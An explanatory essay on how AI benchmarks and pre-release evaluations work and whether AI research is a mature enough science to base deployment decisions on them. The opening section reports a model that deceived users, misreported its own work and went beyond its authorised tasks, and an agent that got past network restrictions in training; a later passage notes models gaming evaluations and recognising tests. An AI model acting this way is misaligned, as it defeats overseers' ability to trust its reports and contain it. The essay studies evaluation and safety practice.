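# How mature is the science of AI, and can its measurements support deployment decisions?

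## Benchmarks and the decisions that rest on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, which is any planned test of an AI system, including probing by experts and trials with human users. Developers run evaluations before they release a system, buyers look at the results before they choose one, and European law refers to evaluations when it sets duties for developers. People disagree about how far such decisions should rely on the results. The disagreement is partly about statistics and partly about whether AI research as a whole is yet the kind of science whose measurements should settle these decisions.

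### Two decisions of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, traces the decision to internal tests in which the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor had, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it would also rely on external tools when doing so was unsafe. The model did improve in one respect, as it stopped short less often when a task became hard, a failing that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't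 quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling the user what work it had done.

OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. (The company also paused training of its most capable models that month after an agent got past network restrictions during a training run, but Mint notes that this was a different model.) Rai's account gives neither the model's score nor the bar it had to meet, so outsiders know that it failed and did worse than its predecessor, but they cannot check how far below the bar it fell.

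Six days earlier Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had released Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of it, assesses Opus 5.5 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons of catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to two earlier models.

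Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the July predecessor of Opus 5.5, concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. The company treats its stronger models as passing because they are more capable than models it had already assumed to pass. The CB-2 judgement on Opus 5.5 relied on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from earlier in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists the weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold: few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration on technical matters, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses.

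One company held back a model and the other released one, each citing its own tests. Looking at how a single score is produced helps show what those tests can support.

### From a question to a score

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", with four options lettered A to D and the right answer, nitrogen, at B. The model receives the question through a harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools and limits for a test and scores the answers. The harness first builds a prompt, to which it may add an instruction to finish with a single letter and a few solved examples. It sends the prompt to the model under certain settings, such as how much text the model may produce and whether it may search the web. Scoring code then looks for a letter in the model's response, compares it with the answer key, and records 1 for a match and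 0 for anything else. Where no key exists, as with an essay or a research plan, a person or another AI model grades the answer against a rubric. The harness repeats this process for every question, sometimes several times because the same prompt can yield different answers, and averages the results to get the score.

A model may score zero on the nitrogen question because it lacks the fact, but also because it wrote "nitrogen" without the letter, reached its output limit, or declined to answer. Refusals are a problem in tests of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic found that they lowered several of Mythos 5.1's scores, so it took those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if misused, but the version that produced those scores was not quite the same as the one released.

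Changes to the harness can move scores too. The tests for Mythos 5.1 included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that involve images. Anthropic had recently updated its version to support newer models' reasoning settings. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. These deviations are small, and Anthropic does not consider them meaningful, but they reversed the two models' ranking even though neither model had changed.

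The basic logic of benchmarking is that if test conditions stay constant, any difference in the responses must come from the systems. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) trace this logic back to the 1980s in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*. Their survey of more than 125 papers found six traditions of evaluation, of which benchmarking is only one. Benchmarks usually report an average, while safety tests often look for the worst case. Safety tests often use red-teaming, in which people or automated agents try to provoke bad behaviour.

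Some evaluations are practical exercises rather than exams. For Mythos 5.1, Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, ran an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models. Each of five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop pathogen. Two teams included plant pathologists, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The sample is very small, but the exercise bears directly on whether a model can replace scarce expertise. Its result is in some tension with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, which Anthropic says it holds with some uncertainty.

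### What a score is a measure of

People who test a system usually care about an underlying ability or tendency, such as reasoning or honesty, which measurement theorists call a construct. Burden and colleagues distinguish observing a system's score on a benchmark from claiming that the system is poor at arithmetic. The claim is about a construct, so it needs further argument beyond the score.

The argument has to cover construct validity, external validity and measurement reliability, which the driving test illustrates. The test's construct is the ability to drive safely. The test has construct validity to the degree that it measures this ability, and it loses some if learners can pass by memorising the streets around the test centre. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. A learner who passed on a dry morning may not cope with a motorway at night in rain.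 Measurement reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result, so a learner who passes with one examiner would also pass with another. A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing, for example if every examiner agrees on how well a candidate knows the streets around the test centre.

All of these can go wrong in AI testing, and the work on Mythos 5.1 has an example of each. One automated test asks a model to design DNA fragments that would slip past gene-synthesis companies' screening and then assemble into a virus. Anthropic plans to retire it because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically, which is a doubt about construct validity. Another test measures how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with one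 of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the campaign's targets were simulated people, and the test also seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Whether real people would respond as the simulated ones did is a question of external validity.

Reliability was a problem in the chemists' red-teaming. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it added nothing to textbooks and a simple web search. Each chemist rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so the gap may reflect different tasks as well as different judges. There were too few raters to separate these two effects.

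### Ranking systems and clearing a bar

People can use benchmark scores relatively, to rank systems, or absolutely, to judge whether a single score is high or low enough for some purpose.

The driving test again makes the difference plain. Suppose that a pass allows at most 15 minor faults, and that one examiner is so strict that she records four more than she should for every learner. Her ranking of the learners is exactly right. Her passes and fails are wrong for everybody near the line. An error that all candidates share does no harm to relative use and can ruin absolute use. (Errors that affect only some candidates harm both.)

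Most published comparisons of AI systems are relative. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on an index that combines ten evaluations. That ranks it first among 212 models, whose median score is 25. The score has no absolute meaning, so a hospital could not decide from it whether to use the model. The ranking also depends on which tests are chosen. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of complex command-line tasks, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on a benchmark of business automation and on one of scientific research tasks. Anthropic cautioned that small gaps between leading models no longer reliably reflect differences in real use, and that its Fable 5.1, which scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench,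 is closer to Opus 5.5 in practice than in benchmark scores. This caution is more credible than most claims in a launch announcement, because a developer has little commercial reason to play down its newest model's lead.

Weapons tests call for absolute use. Before testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had fixed the levels that it would regard as notable:

| Test | Level that counts as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
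|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the average of human experts | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA screening | all criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded from these results and its other evidence that the model may cross CB-1. The word "may" is appropriate, because readers can learn little from a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80 unless someone can explain why the threshold is 0.80 and how a score on the task translates into help for a real attacker. No test produces a score for CB-2, so the company weighs several kinds of evidence and makes a judgement.

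That judgement is absolute in form, but it relies heavily on comparison. Anthropic cleared Opus 5 of CB-2 because other evidence indicated that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this domain, and it cleared Opus 5.5 largely because that model resembled Mythos 5.1. Such reasoning saves effort and is often sound, but it carries forward any mistake in the earlier judgement, and gains that each look unremarkable beside the last model can add up to a large one. The Astra decision also combined a comparison with an absolute standard, since the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and fell below OpenAI's bar.

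### Who pays for a wrong decision

A deployment decision is a choice to release, buy, restrict or withhold an AI system. A wrong decision harms different people in each case.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Typical error | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Developer | The tests missed a dangerous ability or tendency | Users, and people who never touched the system |
| Buy | Company or public body | The system does worse at the buyer's own work than its scores suggested | The buyer, and its customers or patients |
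| Restrict | Developer or regulator | The limits are too loose, or too tight | Victims of misuse if too loose; legitimate users if too tight |
| Withhold | Developer or regulator | The system was safe enough after all | The developer, which loses sales, and users, who lose a better tool |

The first row is the troubling one because the party that decides is not the party most exposed, and it often runs the tests too. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though it also brought in outsiders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, and Frontier Design among those who tested that model before release.

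Errors in the third row are less dramatic and probably more common. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin in its cybersecurity filters while it works to reduce false alarms, so the filters will block some harmless requests. Biologists can apply for an exemption through a verification programme if the safeguards block their work.

Buyers and regulators also want different things from a test, even when they use the same words for it. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" to mean testing whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies adopting AI use it to mean testing whether the system can do a particular job. They find a similar ambiguity in the European Union's AI Act, where one article uses "evaluation" for measuring capabilities and another uses it for identifying risks. A company choosing between two products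 can often rely on a test that only ranks them, but a regulator deciding whether a product is safe needs more than a ranking, because the better of two systems may still be dangerous.

### How far release decisions rest on tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, gives the broadest account of current practice. It reports that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of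 the practices by law.

Companies added safeguards to their 2025 releases because tests had not shown that the models were safe, though they had not shown that the models were dangerous either. This cautious rule requires less from the measurements, since an inconclusive result is enough to trigger it. Anthropic makes a related point in its account of Opus 5, that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether the model has precisely crossed it. The decision then depends more on the safeguards than on the score, so it matters how well the safeguards have been tested. But when a company leaves a safeguard off because it reads a test as showing that a model lacks some ability, the decision depends on the test being right.

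Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness), so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

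Companies are therefore relying on tests more as the tests become harder to trust. To judge whether they are right to do so, we need to know how to tell when a field such as AI research is mature enough for its measurements to deserve confidence, how uncertain its claims are about individual systems and about progress between them, and what evidence would be enough when a mistake could do serious harm.

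## How people judge whether a science is mature

Philosophers, sociologists and statisticians have proposed several ways to tell a mature science from an immature one. Most of them took physics as the mature case and sociology or psychology as the doubtful one. AI does not closely resemble any of these fields, and it does well on some of the tests and badly on others.

### Agreement on how to work

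The best-known test comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is an achievement from which a field takes its theories, methods and questions, as physicists did from Newton's *Principia*. A field without one is pre-paradigm. Its members belong to rival schools with different foundations and have what Kuhn called "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution". Normal science begins when one paradigm wins wide acceptance. Researchers then stop arguing over foundations and apply the paradigm to more problems with greater precision. Kuhn considered this change a sign of maturity.

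By this standard AI began as a pre-paradigm field. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs its history from archives and 45 interviews. In the decades after 1956, some researchers tried to imitate human thinking, while others worked from formal logic or from networks of artificial neurons. They disagreed about what intelligence was, so they had no shared way to decide who was ahead. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said of his colleague John McCarthy's logical approach: "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't." Benchmarks later gave the field a common measure of success. Scores then rose in small, steady steps, which Koch and Peterson liken to Kuhn's normal science.

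The paradigm itself is harder to identify. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, suggest that "model-types" such as deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, serve many of the functions of a paradigm. Researchers committed to deep learning take its famous successes as a sign that it will succeed elsewhere. Like Kuhn's scientists, they choose problems that extend its reach, and when it fails they look for a remedy within it. But a model-type is not a theory or a set of hypotheses about the world, so AI seems to have acquired the working habits of normal science without the theory that usually comes with them.

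On a stricter reading of Kuhn, which requires a single paradigm, computing is still pre-paradigm. Kiasari (2025), in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, observes that several styles of programming coexist and that programmers mix them freely. Kiasari attributes the pre-paradigm verdict partly to the requirement itself. Kuhn admitted that mature sciences also contain rival schools, but said that these are rarer than in other fields and usually stop competing quickly. He did not say how rare or how quickly. Deep learning researchers still disagree over how far to rely on larger models and how far to build helpful assumptions into them, and we cannot use Kuhn's criterion to decide whether that dispute is a sign of immaturity or an ordinary scientific argument.

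Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who wanted a less sociological test than Kuhn's, looked at how scientists respond when predictions fail. In his account, they protect a research programme's core hypotheses and adjust its auxiliary ones. The programme is progressive if the adjustments yield new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but they never found it.

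Deep learning researchers make a similar move. Dotan and Milli note that when a model fails, its defenders may blame a lack of data or computing power rather than the type of model. Lakatos would allow this if adding data and computing power then produced the results the defenders predicted, and on benchmark scores it largely has. By this measure deep learning is a progressive programme. But the prediction that a larger model will score higher is coarse. A company deciding whether to release the next model also needs to know which tasks it will master and how it will behave when it fails, and can't learn either from this prediction.

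### Consensus and the speed of discovery

The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1994 that the natural sciences follow a pattern he called "high-consensus, rapid-discovery science", in which researchers agree on earlier results and move quickly to new ones. Kuhn thought consensus made rapid discovery possible, while Collins thought each encourages the other and traced both to equipment. Scientists who inherit an instrument can modify it to produce new phenomena, and they gain more prestige from the next discovery than from disputing the last one. Social scientists have no comparable line of instruments, so in Collins's view they keep returning to old disputes.

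Early AI researchers were ambitious, but their computers were so weak that they tested their theories on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks around a table. Researchers today have fast processors, large shared datasets and a succession of models they can modify, which is close to what Collins had in mind.

AI researchers have also converged on one method, deep learning. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues for keywords linked to five approaches, and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Output on deep learning surged in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level even though the field was growing fast.

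It is less clear whether this is the kind of consensus that Collins admired. Koch and Peterson call it an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop, and attribute it mainly to deep learning's advantage in using large datasets and fast hardware. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, describes how deep learning and benchmarks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that researchers found it hard to judge them in any other way. Researchers who converge on a method because it wins on agreed benchmarks have a consensus about what works on those benchmarks, but they may still disagree about why it works or what else it is good for.

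Richard Whitley, another sociologist of science, used two scales in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984). Task uncertainty is the degree to which researchers cannot predict what their work will produce, or agree on what the results mean and which problems matter. Mutual dependence is how much they need one another's results, methods and approval to make a recognized contribution. Physics has low task uncertainty and high mutual dependence. Much of management research is the reverse, and scholars there can build careers on local problems with their own methods.

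AI researchers depend heavily on one another because they share software, benchmarks and published models, and many also depend on a few companies for computing power. Their task uncertainty is mixed, because benchmarks define the problem to work on and what counts as success, but researchers are much less certain how to achieve it. Koch and Peterson report that training a large network takes intuition, trial and error, and potentially thousands of false starts, which is partly why some researchers have compared the work to alchemy. Whitley's scales describe AI better than a single line from immature to mature, because they allow for a field that is well organised but whose researchers are still unsure of their methods.

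### Measuring consensus

These accounts rest largely on historical judgement. Others have tried to measure maturity, first by using citations. In 1970 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed an index of how quickly papers stop being cited, reasoning that fast-moving fields discard old work sooner. Its ranking of the sciences matched the usual one. Later researchers showed that the index mostly reflected how fast each literature was growing, since a growing field has more recent papers to cite. AI's literature is growing quickly, so AI would score very well on the index for that reason alone.

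Stephen Cole's *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983) separated a discipline's core, the settled knowledge in its undergraduate textbooks, from its research frontier. Cole found evidence of consensus in the core. At the frontier, he compared disciplines using peers' evaluations of new research, citations and other signs of agreement, and found few differences between those at opposite ends of the supposed hierarchy of sciences.

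Deployment decisions can depend on frontier claims, such as whether a model released this month can help someone build a weapon. If Cole was right, experts disagree about frontier claims in physics too, so even if AI has a mature core, that would not show that its newest measurements deserve trust.

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, made the most thorough attempt to put numbers on Kuhn's and Collins's ideas. They took titles and abstracts from a 5% random sample of articles in eight disciplines, published between 1991 and 2011, which gave them 167,959 documents. They reasoned that researchers who share a paradigm will concentrate their language on a limited set of words. Their measure of consensus is

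consensus = 1 − H / log V

where V is the number of different words in the sample and H is its Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the writing is spread over those words. Suppose a tiny discipline uses only four words. If it uses them equally often, H equals log V and consensus is 0. If one word makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, consensus rises to about 0.32.

They then divided the texts into three-year periods and compared each period with the one before. Their measure of rapid discovery is high when few words carry over. Their measure of stability is high when the words that carry over are the ones researchers use most. Kuhn and Collins would expect a mature science to score highly on both, with a stable core and quick turnover at the edges.

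The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. Physics scored highest on consensus and stability, and chemistry on rapid discovery. Economics was more stable than biology. Evans and colleagues suggest this may be because economists increasingly use mathematical models. Across the eight disciplines, consensus accounted for 95% of the variation in stability and 69% of the variation in rapid discovery, so the three measures seem to reflect one underlying quality.

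These results may partly reflect sample size. The sample included 5% of each discipline, so large disciplines supplied far more text. In the last period, physics had 983,417 words and political science had 59,781. Longer samples contain more rare words, which tends to raise this measure of consensus, and they give steadier word counts, which tends to raise stability. Evans and colleagues found similar results when they drew their samples more broadly, which reduces the concern but does not remove it. They also acknowledge that one word can have several meanings, though they argue that the surrounding vocabulary reveals most such differences.

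AI was not among the eight disciplines. Researchers could run the same analysis on AI conference papers, and I would expect a high score for consensus because AI has a vast literature and most of it now concerns one family of methods. But the score would be hard to interpret, because researchers who all write "reasoning" may mean different things by it. Their shared vocabulary could hide the conceptual disagreement that the measure is supposed to detect.

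In 2010, Daniele Fanelli examined 2,434 papers from across the disciplines that reported testing a hypothesis, and counted how many had positive results, meaning reported support for the hypothesis. He expected researchers in softer sciences to have more freedom to find what they hoped for. The odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, than in space science.

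Fanelli's method does not transfer easily to AI. Many machine-learning papers report that a new method beats older ones without testing an explicit hypothesis. Koch and Peterson found that a record score became nearly required for acceptance at major machine-learning venues. Selecting papers this way would fill the literature with positive results however mature the field was.

### Whether results agree

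Researchers can share a vocabulary and still get conflicting results. In *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (1987), the statistician Larry Hedges applied one test of consistency to 13 reviews from physics and 13 from psychology. He could do this because both fields use essentially the same methods to combine results from many studies. The physics results were not strikingly more consistent than the psychology results.

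His statistic was the Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge. It compares the scatter among several results with the scatter that their stated errors would lead one to expect:

R = √(χ² / (n − 1))

Here n is the number of results. To find χ² (chi-squared), one divides each result's distance from the average by that result's standard error (the typical size of its chance error), squares the answer, and adds up the squares. The average gives more weight to the more precise results. A ratio near 1 means the results differ about as much as expected from their standard errors. A ratio well above 1 means that the stated errors are too small, or that the studies were not measuring the same thing.

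Suppose three laboratories test one model on a benchmark and report scores of 74, 77 and 80. The scores are 3, 0 and 3 points from their average of 77. If each laboratory states an error of 3 points, χ² is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the ratio is √(2/2) = 1, so the laboratories agree about as well as their stated errors predict. If each states an error of 1 point, χ² is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and the ratio is √(18/2) = 3. Chance alone would produce a ratio this large only about once in 8,000 cases, so the stated errors are too small and would have to be three times as large to account for the scatter.

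In AI testing, the error missing from stated uncertainties may well come from the harness. Claude Opus 5's two scores on the Virology Capabilities Test differ by 0.04. If each has a standard error of about 0.03, the ratio is 1, and Anthropic was right to make little of the gap. Variation can also come from the benchmark or the training. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should value ideas over leaderboard gains, cites earlier findings that the choice of test set often decides which method looks better. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can also shift results by more than a reported gain. Laboratories that leave these sources out of their stated errors should expect ratios above 1.

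A low ratio can mislead too. Part of the error in a benchmark score comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Laboratories that use the same questions share this error, so it does not make their results differ. Suppose the three laboratories instead report 76.5, 77 and 77.5, each with an error of 3 points, mostly from the choice of questions. The ratio is about 0.17, which suggests excellent agreement even though a new set of questions might move all three scores to 73. A fair comparison would count only the errors that the laboratories do not share, and would use separate sets of questions to measure the shared errors.

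The ratio also doesn't measure precision. Physicists who measure a particle's mass to a few parts in a million can have the same ratio as psychologists who know an effect only to within half its size. Hedges showed that physicists are not especially good at stating their errors correctly. Physics may still be much more precise, and precision matters a great deal when comparing a score with a safety threshold.

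### Readiness for use

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed a more practical standard in early 2024. Its essay *We need a Science of Evals* divides a field's development into three stages and compares them with the history of aviation.

| Stage | What marks it | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Few or no agreed practices; researchers explore procedures and define basic terms | The early 20th century, when pioneers were mainly trying to make aircraft fly reliably |
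| Maturing | Informal agreement on good practice, not yet firm enough for comprehensive laws | About 1920 to 1950, including the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 |
| Mature | Formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence, and clear consequences for each result | After about 1960, when statistical analysis began to support safety standards and regulators enforced more detailed rules |

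A mature field, on this view, can answer six questions about an evaluation:

1. What precisely does it measure?
2. How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
3. Do its results hold under other conditions?
4. How can testers get the same result when they run it again?
5. Does it offer a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use?
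6. How accurately do results on current systems predict what future systems will do?

Apollo Research judged that testing for dangerous capabilities was still nascent. Institutions have since developed through companies' safety frameworks and the first legal requirements, so by this scheme the field is now maturing. Some laws have arrived before the methods are ready, but the Air Commerce Act did too, so this is not a strong objection to calling the field maturing. The six questions are still hard to answer. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher weapons threshold without anything close to a 1-in-10,000 guarantee.

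Readers raised several objections in the essay's comments. One was that aviation engineers usually need a lower limit on what a machine can do, such as flying a certain distance safely, while testers of dangerous AI often need an upper limit. An upper limit is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that no user will ever find a way to make a model do something. Another reader pointed out that aircraft are safe because engineers know what conditions to expect in flight. A short list of variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, covers most of what matters, but the conditions in which people use a language model vary far more. This reader suggested controlling where a model operates and testing it thoroughly there.

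The essay's defenders replied that a difficult measurement is still worth attempting, and that developers will treat clean results as evidence of safety whatever the testers intended. The second point seems right to me and is a good reason to want upper limits, but it doesn't mean that anyone can obtain them. Another objection, which the defenders largely accepted, was that a field should learn to predict how its systems behave before it agrees on standard procedures, because standards depend on that knowledge. Another commenter added that a field may look mature and still be missing something that only a new paradigm would reveal.

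Engineers also grade individual technologies. In the 1970s the US space agency NASA began to develop technology readiness levels, a scale that now runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in flight. Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to machine learning in 2022. Their version runs from level 0, for first principles, to level 9, for deployment. Reviewers decide whether a project moves up, and they can send it back to an earlier level if they find a problem.

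Readiness levels suit a machine-learning system built for one job, but they are harder to apply to a general-purpose model because its level depends on the job. The same model could be at level 9 for drafting emails and at level 4 for advising on drug doses. The scale also does not grade the science behind a system, since engineers can learn through long testing that something works without knowing why.

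### Whether a common yardstick exists

The work of Evans and colleagues shows that the maturity of different sciences can be compared to some extent, although some people say there is no common yardstick. Their three measures move together and broadly reproduce the order in which academics rank the disciplines. Earlier researchers came close to the same order by measuring the length of dissertations and the share of journal pages taken up by graphs.

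But all these measures were considered credible because they matched the ranking of fields that academics already believed. If one of them placed AI beside physics, we couldn't tell whether AI was more mature than we thought or the measure was less reliable. Hedges's consistency test and Cole's work on the research frontier did not reproduce the ranking, which suggests that the ranking reflects reputation and shared habits better than it reflects the reliability of new results. A ranking also supports only relative use. Deployment decisions often require absolute use, and the sceptics are right about that, because no study has found a level of consensus above which a field's measurements become safe to act on.

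A field can pass one test and fail another for a long time because the tests measure different achievements. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes clear concepts (conceptual rigour), scientific understanding (epistemic rigour) and reliable performance in deployment (operational rigour). Astronomers who followed Ptolemy, for example, shared their methods for more than a thousand years and predicted the positions of the planets usefully well, although they wrongly placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. AI researchers likewise agree more on methods than on explanations, and they can more easily rank two models than determine whether either is safe.

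| Test | What it measures | Verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Whether a field shares one paradigm | Pre-paradigm until the late 1980s; since then normal science in its habits, without an agreed theory |
| Lakatos | Whether a programme makes new predictions that come true | Progressive on benchmark scores; weak on specific abilities and failures |
| Collins | Consensus together with rapid discovery | Passes, though the consensus is mainly about method |
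| Whitley | Task uncertainty and mutual dependence | High dependence; clear goals but uncertain methods |
| Cole | Consensus in the core and at the frontier | Not measured; even mature disciplines disagree at the frontier |
| Evans and colleagues | Concentration and turnover of vocabulary | Not measured; probably high consensus, hard to interpret |
| Fanelli | Share of papers reporting positive results | Hard to apply, because publication favours winning methods |
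| Hedges | Whether results differ more than their stated errors allow | Not measured across the field; probably fails where stated errors omit the harness and random seeds |
| Apollo Research | Agreed standards and statistical confidence in evaluations | Nascent in 2024; maturing now, with most of the six questions open |
| Technology readiness levels | How far one system has progressed towards use | Depends on the system and the job |

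## The view that benchmarks already give a working science of comparison

Some researchers think AI's maturity matters less than it seems, because the field already has a procedure that shows which of two methods works better. On this view, researchers don't need to agree on what intelligence is or why deep learning works, as long as they can agree on which method did better. The best-known proponents are the computer scientists Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht and the statistician David Donoho.

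In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, Hardt lists the usual complaints about benchmarks: they invite gaming, favour large companies, and give results that often fail to carry over to the real world. "All of this is true," he writes. But he argues that the field has plainly advanced, mainly through competition on benchmarks. "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," he writes, and he wants to know why.

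### From reputation to test scores

Before benchmarks, funders had few ways to judge AI research. The main funder was DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose computing director in the early 1960s believed in funding "people, not projects". According to Koch and Peterson, leading groups at three universities received grants of two to three million dollars a year for three decades, with few conditions. By the 1980s, many programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. Grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another, and managers looked for signs of nervousness when researchers presented results.

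Funding for AI shrank in the late 1980s, after companies oversold expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. Speech recognition had been out of favour for longer. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest to show what the funding achieved. Researchers would build programs to transcribe recordings they had never processed. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

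DARPA held the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model uses statistics to estimate the most likely words behind a stretch of sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won decisively.

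(Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, puts these events in a different order, with the 1987 result helping to bring on the collapse in funding. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed the officials responsible for introducing the tests, treat the contest as a response to the collapse.)

Counting correct words was a crude measure, because it ignored meaning and gave trivial words the same weight as important ones. Yet two contests did more to settle the dispute between rules and statistics than years of argument had. The losers had to accept only the count, not the winners' theory of language. A test score is also available at once and a funder can read it without help, whereas peer review and citation may take years to establish whether a contribution matters.

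The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2012 with ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. Neural networks had fallen out of favour because they were slow and difficult to train. A network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was close to one from 1989, but its makers had trained a far larger version on graphics cards. Researchers who had ignored neural networks for a decade could check the result for themselves, which gave them a reason to change their minds.

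### Shared data, shared code and a common target

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), Donoho calls the modern form of this practice "frictionless reproducibility" and identifies three ingredients: researchers share their data, they share code that others can run, and they compete on a challenge with an agreed score. The friction is the work normally needed to build on a published result. A chemist who doubts a result may need months to repeat the experiment. A machine-learning researcher can often download the data and code, reproduce the score the same day, change one component, and see whether the score rises. If it does, she publishes her own code and the next researcher starts from there. Donoho credits this loop with much of the field's recent rapid progress.

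Benchmarking can also work outside AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts the 2024 Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures as the first for research driven by benchmarks. Structural biologists had run a prediction contest for years before Google DeepMind entered it with AlphaFold, so the target and the scoring rule already existed.

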